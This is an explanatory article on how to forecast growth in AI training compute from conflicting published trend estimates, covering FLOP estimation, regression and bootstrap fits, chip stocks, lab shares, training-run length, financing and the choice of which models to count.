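# Forecasting AI compute growth from conflicting trend estimates

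## Compute, growth rates and how a trend is fitted

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. The most closely watched measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Training compute has grown several-fold each year since about 2010, and forecasters extend this trend to estimate how large future models will be and when they will arrive. Published growth rates differ, sometimes widely. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the doubling time at 3.4 months, while *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of about 10 months for the largest models. Estimates differ because analysts count different models, cover different years and use different data. Combining them into one forecast takes some arithmetic and a good deal of judgement.

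### What training compute measures

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The European Union's AI Act defines it slightly more widely, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). A FLOP count is a total. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. People write "FLOPS" for both, so it is worth checking which one a source means.

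Developers often leave the total out of their papers, and analysts then estimate it in one of two ways. The European Commission (2025) explains both in its guidelines for AI developers. One way is to count operations from the design of the model. For a large language model of the common dense type,

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes in training. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter per token to run the model forward and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

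The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

with N chips running for L seconds at a peak speed of H FLOP per second, of which they achieve a fraction U. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the answer is about 10²³ FLOP.

Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, which is small relative to the growth in question, because compute growing at 5×/year rises by 30% in two months. Estimates also depend on which training runs are counted. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final run, because papers seldom report the earlier trial runs.

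### Why forecasters and regulators track it

AI progress comes mainly from better algorithms, more data and more compute. OpenAI focused on compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while the other two are hard to track. In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to greater scale. Compute is still only a proxy for progress, and OpenAI conceded that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

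Regulators like measures they can calculate before a model is finished, such as training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, EU law as of July 2026 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the developer's resulting obligations: notify the Commission within two weeks, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

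As training compute grows, more models pass the Act's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI publishes a dated list of notable models, meaning those with many citations, record results or wide use. No model on the list passed the threshold before OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, but about twenty models had by September 2025. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and anyone planning for an amendment needs a rough estimate of how soon the next twenty models will pass the current threshold.

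### Three ways of stating the same growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ · gᵗ

Analysts state the speed in three ways: as the yearly factor g (written 4×/year), as a doubling time in months, or in orders of magnitude per year (OOM/year), where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Two formulas connect them:

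- yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)
- OOM/year = log₁₀(yearly factor)

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | OOM/year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | about 17,800-fold |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | 625-fold |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | 256-fold |
| 10 months | 2.3× | 0.36 | 28-fold |

The top row is OpenAI's 2018 figure, and the bottom row is the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale models. The 5×/year row between them is the current figure for frontier language models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

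Conversions can also be used to check a claim quickly. OpenAI reported that compute had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. That is a little over 18 doublings, which take just over five years at 3.4 months each. This matches the gap between the two models at the ends of OpenAI's chart, the image-recognition network AlexNet (September 2012) and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero (October 2017).

For large-scale models, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.4 OOM/year and a doubling time of 9.9 months, which give different forecasts because of rounding. A slope of 0.4 OOM/year implies growth of 2.5×/year, or 40-fold over four years, while a doubling time of 9.9 months implies 2.3×/year, or 29-fold. The doubling time is the better figure to convert because it is reported to more digits.

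### Fitting the line

Taking logarithms of the growth equation turns the curve into a straight line:

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + t · log₁₀ g

An analyst therefore plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and draws the best straight line through the points. This is a log-linear fit. Its slope is the growth rate in OOM/year. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible in total. With y for log₁₀ C, and bars for averages, the slope is

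b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, ten models on Epoch AI's list each used more compute than every earlier entry.

| Model | Release | Years since GPT-3 | FLOP | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.00 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | Aug 2021 | 1.20 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 23.57 |
| FLAN 137B | Sep 2021 | 1.27 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.30 |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 1.85 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 24.40 |
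| Minerva | Jun 2022 | 2.09 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 24.43 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.80 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 3.44 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 25.34 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 3.52 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 4.72 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 26.54 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5.11 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 |

The slope is 0.68 OOM/year, or 4.8×/year. A line through only the first and last models would have given 4.2×/year, so the estimate depends on the fitting method even with ten points and no dispute about the data.

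How far to trust the slope depends on its standard error, the typical amount by which it would vary if chance had supplied a different sample of models. The formula is

standard error = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line. Here s is 0.25 OOM (a factor of 1.8) and the standard error is 0.051 OOM/year. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.86 standard errors either side of the slope for ten points, and 1.645 for large samples. That gives 0.58 to 0.78 OOM/year, or 3.8× to 6.0×/year. It is probably too narrow. Each record has to beat the one before, so the points are not independent, and Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting record-setters at all because a few outliers can dominate the result.

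The formula also explains why short windows give imprecise estimates. The sum under the root grows with the number of models and, faster still, with the span of years they cover, so a short window makes the sum small and the interval wide. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.1×/year, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For the part of that period after February 2022, it estimated 4.4×/year, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

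A trend's growth rate can be estimated precisely even when individual models vary widely around it. Epoch AI's fit to 428 notable models gives 4.7×/year, with an interval of 4.3× to 5.2× (the headline above the same table still gives 4.4×). That interval describes the average trend and doesn't predict the compute of any single model. Release date accounts for only 60% of the variance in log compute. For example, two days before GPT-3 came out, Facebook released DETR, a vision model that took nearly 800 times less compute.

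### The bootstrap

The textbook formula assumes that the data points are spread about equally widely around the line along its whole length. Many analysts prefer the bootstrap, which estimates the interval by resampling the data. The analyst draws models at random from the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some models appear more than once and others are left out. The analyst then fits a line to this sample, records the slope, and repeats the process several hundred times. The 90% confidence interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the recorded slopes.

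Epoch AI did this 500 times in a study of the largest models since 2018. The median slope was 4.17×/year, and the 10th and 90th percentiles gave an 80% interval of 3.74× to 4.62×/year. A 90% interval would run from about 3.6× to 4.8×/year. Sevilla and colleagues used 1,000 rounds, and in each one they also multiplied every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 to account for uncertainty in the individual figures. They reported 95% intervals.

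An 80% interval looks more confident than a 95% interval from the same data, so a forecaster has to put them on one footing before comparing them. The simplest way is to work back to the standard error:

standard error ≈ (log₁₀ upper end − log₁₀ lower end) / 2z

with z = 1.28 for an 80% interval, 1.645 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. For the fit to 428 models this gives 0.025 OOM/year.

### What the interval leaves out

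A 90% confidence interval is produced by a procedure that works nine times in ten: if an analyst repeatedly drew samples from the same source and computed an interval from each, 90% of those intervals would contain the true slope. That rate depends on the samples coming from the same source, and a forecast can go wrong in two ways that resampling will not reveal.

The analyst may have picked the wrong series. Epoch AI reran its fits using only data from before June 2020, to see what a forecaster would have found at the time. Compute had been growing at 3.2×/year for notable models (90% interval 2.7× to 3.8×) and at 6.9×/year for frontier models, defined as those in the top 10 by compute at release (5.9× to 8.0×). The two fits used the same database and method, but their intervals do not overlap. The 4–5×/year that Epoch AI recommends as a summary of recent growth falls in the gap between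 them. Each interval was a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty in its own series' growth rate, but neither included the uncertainty about which series to use.

A trend may also change after the data end. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that large-scale models doubled their compute every 3.0 months between late 2015 and the end of 2017 (95% interval 2.1 to 3.5 months), and every 8.7 months over the next four years (interval 5.4 to 14.6 months). Growth therefore fell from 16×/year to 2.6×/year. The first estimate was based on seven models, but including more models from the same two years would only have narrowed its interval around the old rate.

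### Why a small disagreement matters

The difference between 4×/year and 5×/year is small next to those swings, but it compounds. Over four years, 4×/year gives 256-fold growth and 5×/year gives 625-fold, so the second forecast is 2.4 times the first. The choice of rate matters less for forecasting when models will cross a threshold than for forecasting how large they will be on a given date. At 5×/year, compute reaches 256-fold growth after about three years and five months instead of four years.

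A forecaster first defines the quantity, since "AI compute" might mean the largest training run, a typical notable model or the world's stock of chips. The forecaster then weights each published estimate by its relevance (how closely the models it covers match the ones in question) and its recency (how far it rests on conditions that still hold). Next, the forecaster states an uncertainty range wide enough to allow for a wrong series or a broken trend, and finally checks the whole method against known outcomes.

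## Fixing the quantity to be forecast

In late 2026, Epoch AI's estimates of growth in AI compute include 2.5×, 3.3×, 4×, 4.6× and 5× a year. These estimates conflict very little. For example, the 2.5× refers to chips sold and the 5× to the training runs of the largest language models, so both can be right.

### The series current in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard carries several of the series, and short notes by its staff supply most of the others. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) tracks chip sales. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) covers inference, the running of trained models for users.

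| Series and what it counts | Growth per year | Dates | Question it helps with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the top 5 language models | 5× | since 2020 | How large will the biggest training runs be? | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | How fast is new capacity arriving? | Juniewicz and You |
| Total stock of AI chips | 3.3× | since 2022 | How much compute exists? | Epoch AI |
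| Largest data centre, by computing capacity | 3.3× (doubling in 7 months) | since August 2024 | How big a run fits on one site? | Epoch AI |
| Largest data centre, by power | 2.3× (doubling in 10 months) | since mid-2024 | How much electricity must one site secure? | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending | Anthropic 4×, OpenAI 3× | Anthropic: 2023 to Q3 2026 | How large a bill must a lab finance? | Josh You |
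| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | How much more does a dollar buy? | Epoch AI |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6× (8-bit compute: 2.6×) | one year | How many agents could run at once? | Li |

The hardware series mostly use the H100-equivalent as their unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The unit measures rated performance, and the work chips do in practice can grow at a different rate. On Li's figures, the world's capacity for running agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew about 1.8 times as much in a year as its nominal compute. A forecast of how many agents will be at work in 2028 would therefore be far too low if it used the chip series. The natural use of inference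 capacity is to compare it with demand for tokens, as *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) does, and that demand appears to be growing much faster.

The two data-centre series differ because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Dividing the growth in computing capacity (3.3×/year) by the growth in power (2.3×/year) gives a gain of about 1.4×/year at the record sites. The two records can also belong to different sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second at 946 megawatts but had the most computing capacity of any known site, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

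The period measured also matters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used a dataset of over 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every 9 months between 2019 and 2025. The record-site series, which starts in August 2024, has a doubling time of 7 months.

For data centres, a forecaster can also check what builders are already constructing. Epoch AI's fitted line starts at 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Extended at a doubling every 7 months, it reaches about 1.3 million in November 2026, a little below Colossus 2, and about 5.2 million in January 2028. The largest site planned for that month is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million, which would mean a doubling time of nearly 11 months from now on. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so most of the sites that could open by then should already be visible from the air. I would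 therefore trust the plans over the line. My main reservation is that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database held an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, and one very large site missing from it would raise the record.

### Stock and flow

Chips sold in a quarter are a flow, an amount added during a period. All the chips sold so far are a stock, an amount that exists on a date. The two are tied together by simple bookkeeping. With S for the stock at the end of a year and F for the year's sales,

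growth of the stock = Sₜ / Sₜ₋₁ = 1 + Fₜ / Sₜ₋₁

If sales have always grown by the same factor each year, the stock grows by that factor too. If sales growth then slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a few years, because each year's sales are still large relative to the existing stock.

Sales growth did slow. Epoch AI's chip tables of January 2026 put Nvidia's sales at about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 a year later, a 5.8-fold rise. Since 2024, sales across the industry have grown 2.5×/year. Three figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) are enough to reconstruct the stock: about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, the total tripled that year, and 2.7 times as much compute was added in 2025 as in 2024. The last two rows of the table below assume that sales keep growing 2.5×/year.

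| Year | Sales (millions) | Stock at year end (millions) | Growth of sales | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 2.7× | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 136.7 | 2.5× | 2.6× |

The stock's growth rate falls towards 2.5× a year without any new setback. The figure of 3.3× a year since 2022, which is older than the 2.5× now featured on Epoch AI's dashboard, is an average over this decline, so a forecaster who carried it into 2027 would overshoot. Part of the 3.3× may also reflect wider coverage, because the tables include Google's chips only from late 2022 and those of Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Those last three companies made up 25% of the total in the first quarter of 2024.

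The count includes retired chips, but this makes little difference because chips sold before 2024 make up less than a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI reports some evidence that sales growth may be slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, adds to the company's revenue. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page shows Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubling between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

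### Multiplying growth rates

When one quantity is the product of two others, its growth factor is the product of theirs. This lets a forecaster test one series against another:

compute bought = spending × performance per dollar

Epoch AI notes that the large cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by the 1.49× gain in performance per dollar gives 2.5×/year, which matches the growth of chip sales. This agreement is reassuring, but less so than it seems, because the sales and performance figures share much of their data.

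The same calculation for OpenAI gives 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5×/year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of 3.7× and then 4.5×. For Anthropic the calculation gives 6×/year, a figure I'd treat with more caution. Both labs rent nearly all their compute, so how much they get per dollar depends on rents rather than chip prices. By May 2026, the hourly rent of AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. A lab that triples its budget while rents rise 30% gets only 2.3 times as many hours on the same kind of chip.

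### How long labs can outgrow the industry

OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew more slowly. This can't go on indefinitely, because

a lab's compute = its share × world compute

If the leading labs grow 4×/year and the world 2.5×/year, their share of world compute multiplies by 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Starting from 25%, they would reach 100% after

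t = log(1 / 0.25) / log(1.6) ≈ 2.9 years

or around the end of 2028.

The answer depends on who counts as a leading lab and on how fast the world's stock grows. If Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are included, the median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million in operation if new chips take one quarter to install, or 51% of 12 million if they take two. The table shows how many years it would take the labs to hold the world's entire stock if their own compute grows 4× per year.

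| Share at end of 2025 | World grows 2.5×/year | World grows 3×/year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 25% | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 38% | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |

World compute is a stock, so the labs' growth should strictly be compared with the growth of that stock (2.7×, 2.6× and so on, if sales grow 2.5× per year). Starting from 25%, this comparison moves the date only to early 2029.

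The extrapolation becomes unrealistic well before the labs' share reaches 100%, however. In the 2.5× world, with the labs starting at 25%, everyone else's compute would double in the first year, grow by half in the second and fall to nothing in the third. Those other users include the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, Google's cloud customers and most of the Chinese AI industry, and they won't all give up their chips. Competition for chips would probably raise the labs' rents around 2027 or 2028, and the rise in rents during 2026 could be an early sign of this.

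The labs could sustain their growth by raising the whole industry's growth to match. Once their growth and the world's converge, growing 4×/year would require AI capital expenditure to multiply by about 4 / 1.49 = 2.7 every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is already around 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, frontier compute growth slows to something like the industry's rate, which is still fast by ordinary standards.

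If a cap slows the growth of a lab's total compute, the lab could still keep its largest training run growing for some time by taking compute from experiments and from serving customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of runs of GPT-4's size at once.

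### How long a training run can last

Developers have also trained bigger models by training for longer (more chips and faster chips account for the rest of the growth). Epoch AI finds that training time grew 1.4× per year among 38 of the largest language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. This source of growth has a natural limit, when training runs reach about nine months.

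The reason is opportunity cost. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A longer run does more computing, but it has to begin earlier, with older chips and older algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length T delivers a result proportional to

T · e^(−rT)

which is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI takes algorithmic progress to be worth 3×/year and hardware 1.35×/year. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because nobody knows the pace of algorithmic progress very well. Using the newer hardware figure of 1.49×/year shortens the answer only to 8.0 months. If algorithms were improving 6×/year it would fall to under six months.

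If the current trend continues, training times will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029, so some labs may already be there. If nothing replaces the lost growth, training compute would slow from 5×/year to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6×/year. Epoch AI also says that longer runs have supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018, which is a larger share than 1.4× out of 5× would suggest. Removing a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale would leave 2.9×/year. Over three years, training compute would grow 125-fold at 5×/year, about 46-fold at 3.6×/year and 25-fold at 2.9×/year.

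Labs can respond by adding chips faster, but they then reach the share-of-world ceiling sooner. They can also spread one run over several sites, which makes the largest single data centre a poorer guide to the size of the largest training run.

### Whether the money runs out first

A slowdown could come earlier if investors become less willing to fund AI companies. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports, from the company's securities filing, that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. These obligations are fixed, but much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term contracts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page shows that, as of June 2026, the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the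 third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw down savings to keep building. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest funding round fell well short of its $30 billion target.

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter is weak evidence about compute. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but Josh You puts compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter at just under $10 billion, which is less than the quarter's revenue of $17 billion. If those figures are right, most of the loss came from costs other than compute and infrastructure.

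Fast revenue growth is one reason to doubt a financing squeeze. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. That 3.5× increase outpaces the growth in either company's compute spending. Lenders have also supplied nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's buildout, much of it when the company's annualised revenue was only about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

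How much we can learn from those loans depends on whose credit backed them. Of the $34.5 billion lent for chips, Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion. The other $4.5 billion depends on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the machines, and it pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected portion. Google backed the data centre loans in a similar way. The lenders, Broadcom and others hope to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. The first deal covered a little over one gigawatt, so at the same price per gigawatt the whole programme would cost several hundred billion dollars, and it isn't clear that the suppliers could guarantee most of that.

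The filing also gives a rough idea of how much growth Anthropic's existing contracts cover. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute. If that spending kept growing 4×/year, it would use up the contracted $448 billion by about autumn 2028. Spread over the period to the end of 2030, the same sum would pay for growth of only about 1.5×/year. Anthropic can sign more contracts, so this lower rate is a floor rather than a forecast. Money looks sufficient for 2027, but continuing the 4×/year trend beyond 2028 would depend on new deals.

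### Would the series have to change?

To help decide which of these series belong in a forecast, a forecaster can ask whether each one would have to be different if the target came out ten times larger than expected.

If the largest training run of 2028 were ten times larger, the training-compute series would have to change, because the run is one of its data points. The largest single data centre would probably have to change too, because the run would need a bigger site, more time or several linked sites, and its duration could not be extended much. Worldwide chip sales could stay almost the same, because one run uses such a small share of them, and so could the capacity for running agents. If the target is instead the power that a developer must secure for one campus, the order is nearly reversed. The power series would have to change, while training compute could stay the same if the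 campus only served customers.

The test helps forecasters avoid treating two growth rates as support for each other just because they match. The total stock of chips and the largest data centre both grow 3.3×/year in the table above, but the largest site holds under a tenth of the world's chips, so its owner could double or cancel it and the stock would barely change.

A series that fails the test can still be useful as a limit. World chip production is a poor predictor of next year's largest run, but it constrains how long labs can keep quadrupling their compute.

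The best-known trend is sometimes the wrong one to use. For example, a regulator can't forecast how many models will pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP from the growth rate of the top five language models, 5×/year. Dozens of smaller models could pass the threshold even if the compute used to train the top five didn't grow.

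## Choosing which models to count

The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which models the forecaster includes in the fit. In May 2024, Epoch AI calculated eight growth rates from one database. The study's data end before most of today's largest models came out, so it is now mainly useful as an example of method.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
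| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier models (top 10 at release) | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Recent frontier models | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Recent top language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× |
| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× |
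| Meta AI's top models | from July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× |

These are 90% intervals, except possibly those for recent top language models and for Meta, which are labeled 80% in the study's summary table and 90% in its main text. For the language models, the standard error is 0.15 OOM/year if the interval is 80% and 0.11 if it is 90%. A cautious forecaster would use 0.15.

The first two rows cover the same fourteen years, during which the gap between the frontier and the average notable model widened about 30-fold. Sevilla and colleagues thought the largest models pulled away because big companies had bigger budgets. Some of the widening also comes from counting a fixed number of models, because a top 10 becomes more selective as the field grows from, say, 20 models to 300. The top-10 trend still suits a forecast of the largest training runs, but a forecast for typical models needs the slower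 rate.

The third row is lower than the second only because it starts later, after frontier growth had slowed.

### Language models catching up

Language models grew 9.5×/year because they started small. In June 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and developers scaled language models up over the next three years. The largest ones reached the frontier of the whole field around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, and after that they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

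If a group of models starts a factor G below the frontier and closes the gap in T years, while the frontier grows by a factor g each year, then the group grows by

g · G^(1/T)

each year. For example, closing a 100-fold gap in three years while the frontier grows 5×/year requires growth of 23×/year. Epoch AI's fits suggest that something like this happened. A single line through the running top 10 language models gives 10×/year for the whole period, but a line that can bend gives 5×/year after mid-2020. For both to be right, growth before the bend must have been roughly 25×/year. The figure of 9.5×/year therefore averages a sprint that is over and a slower trend that continued.

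Using the wrong growth rate would have produced a large forecasting error. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, growth of 9.5×/year implies that the largest model by July 2025 would use 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while 5×/year implies 6.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, released that month, was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The catch-up explanation is probably right, but the 2024 data left some room for doubt. The interval for growth after mid-2020 runs up to 7.3×/year, and for all notable language models, rather than just the top 10, a straight line fitted better than one with a change in slope.

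Analysts can remove most of the catch-up effect by selecting the largest models across all fields before picking out the language models. When Epoch AI compared Chinese models with others, it took each group's running top 10 across all fields and then kept only the language models, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. A 2018 language model that was large for its kind but small compared with the top models in other fields drops out under this order, but would stay in if the analyst picked out language models first.

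The same pattern appeared again with reasoning training, in which a model attempts difficult problems and learns from feedback on its answers. OpenAI's o3 probably used ten times as much compute for this stage as o1, which came out four months earlier. That is a rate of 1,000×/year. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the reasoning stage of a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, when the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. The time needed to catch up is the gap divided by the difference in growth rates, all in orders of magnitude:

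t = 2.2 / (3.0 − 0.6) ≈ 0.9 years

Epoch AI therefore expected reasoning compute to reach the frontier within about a year, after which its growth would slow to the general rate of about 4× per year.

### Where the frontier begins

Epoch AI defines the frontier as the top 10 models, but it also tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and the growth rate stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× per year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of rule to training costs and found that they grew at similar rates for the top 3, 5, 10 and 20.

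These checks vary the cut-off but keep the same type of rule. Under the older rule from Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 paper, the same data to May 2024 give a growth rate of 3.7× per year, with a 90% interval of 3.4× to 4.0×. Over four years, the difference between 5.3× and 3.7× compounds to a factor of about four.

The older rule selects models whose log compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Sevilla and colleagues say they first picked the unusually large models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their picks. They also tried thresholds of 0.6 and 0.54, which lowered the growth estimate for 2016–2022 only from 2.2× to 2.0× per year. Both rules hold up in their own sensitivity tests but still give different results.

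One likely reason is that a threshold set relative to the average rises with it, so the models it selects will tend to follow the slower trend of notable models as a whole. That can't be the full explanation, because 3.7× is lower than even the 4.1× for notable models. Cottier and colleagues found another effect when they selected models by distance from the compute trend. Their rule imposed an artificially flat floor and left out many early models, which made costs appear to grow more slowly. They prefer a top 10 partly because it depends less on how many small models the database includes.

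A fixed threshold also makes growth look slower. Suppose that three models come out each year, using 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP in the first year, and that all three sizes grow 5×/year. Two years later, the new models use 2.5 × 10²², 2.5 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who counts only models of at least 10²³ FLOP includes one model from the first year and two from the third. The geometric mean of those two is 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the analyst measures growth of 2.8×/year instead of 5×/year. Epoch AI's database labels models above 10²³ FLOP "large-scale", which is useful for counting how many models fall under a regulation but a poor basis for estimating a growth rate.

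In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) used a third rule, keeping every model with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. Under this rule, a single huge model can exclude most others for years.

Frontier can also mean the best-performing models, and this definition changes the growth estimate far more. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.6×/year, while the compute of the most compute-intensive models grew 5×/year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was among the largest models but didn't clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks. A forecast of how much compute the best model of 2028 will use depends on whether the gap between the best-performing and the largest models persists.

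The criteria for "notable models" have changed. In the 2024 study, a model could qualify with 1,000 citations. By June 2026, the citation threshold in Epoch AI's documentation was 5,000, but a model could also qualify if it cost more than $1 million to train, or more than 1% of the cost of the most expensive model if that is higher. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the most expensive model of 2017 cost $600,000, so by their figures the cost rule can add models only at the recent end of the trend line. Because the rule selects expensive models, those it adds are large, which probably makes the line steeper. The estimated growth rate for notable models rose from 4.1× per year in the 2024 study to 4.4× on Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page in September 2025 and 4.7× in Epoch AI's fit to 428 models. Some of that rise may come from the new criteria.

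### AlphaGo

DeepMind's 2017 Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, more than two years later, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI excluded both Go programs from its estimate of recent frontier growth. Including them lowers the estimate from 4.2× to 3.3× per year (90% interval 2.8× to 4.1×) and shrinks a four-year forecast by a factor of about 2.5.

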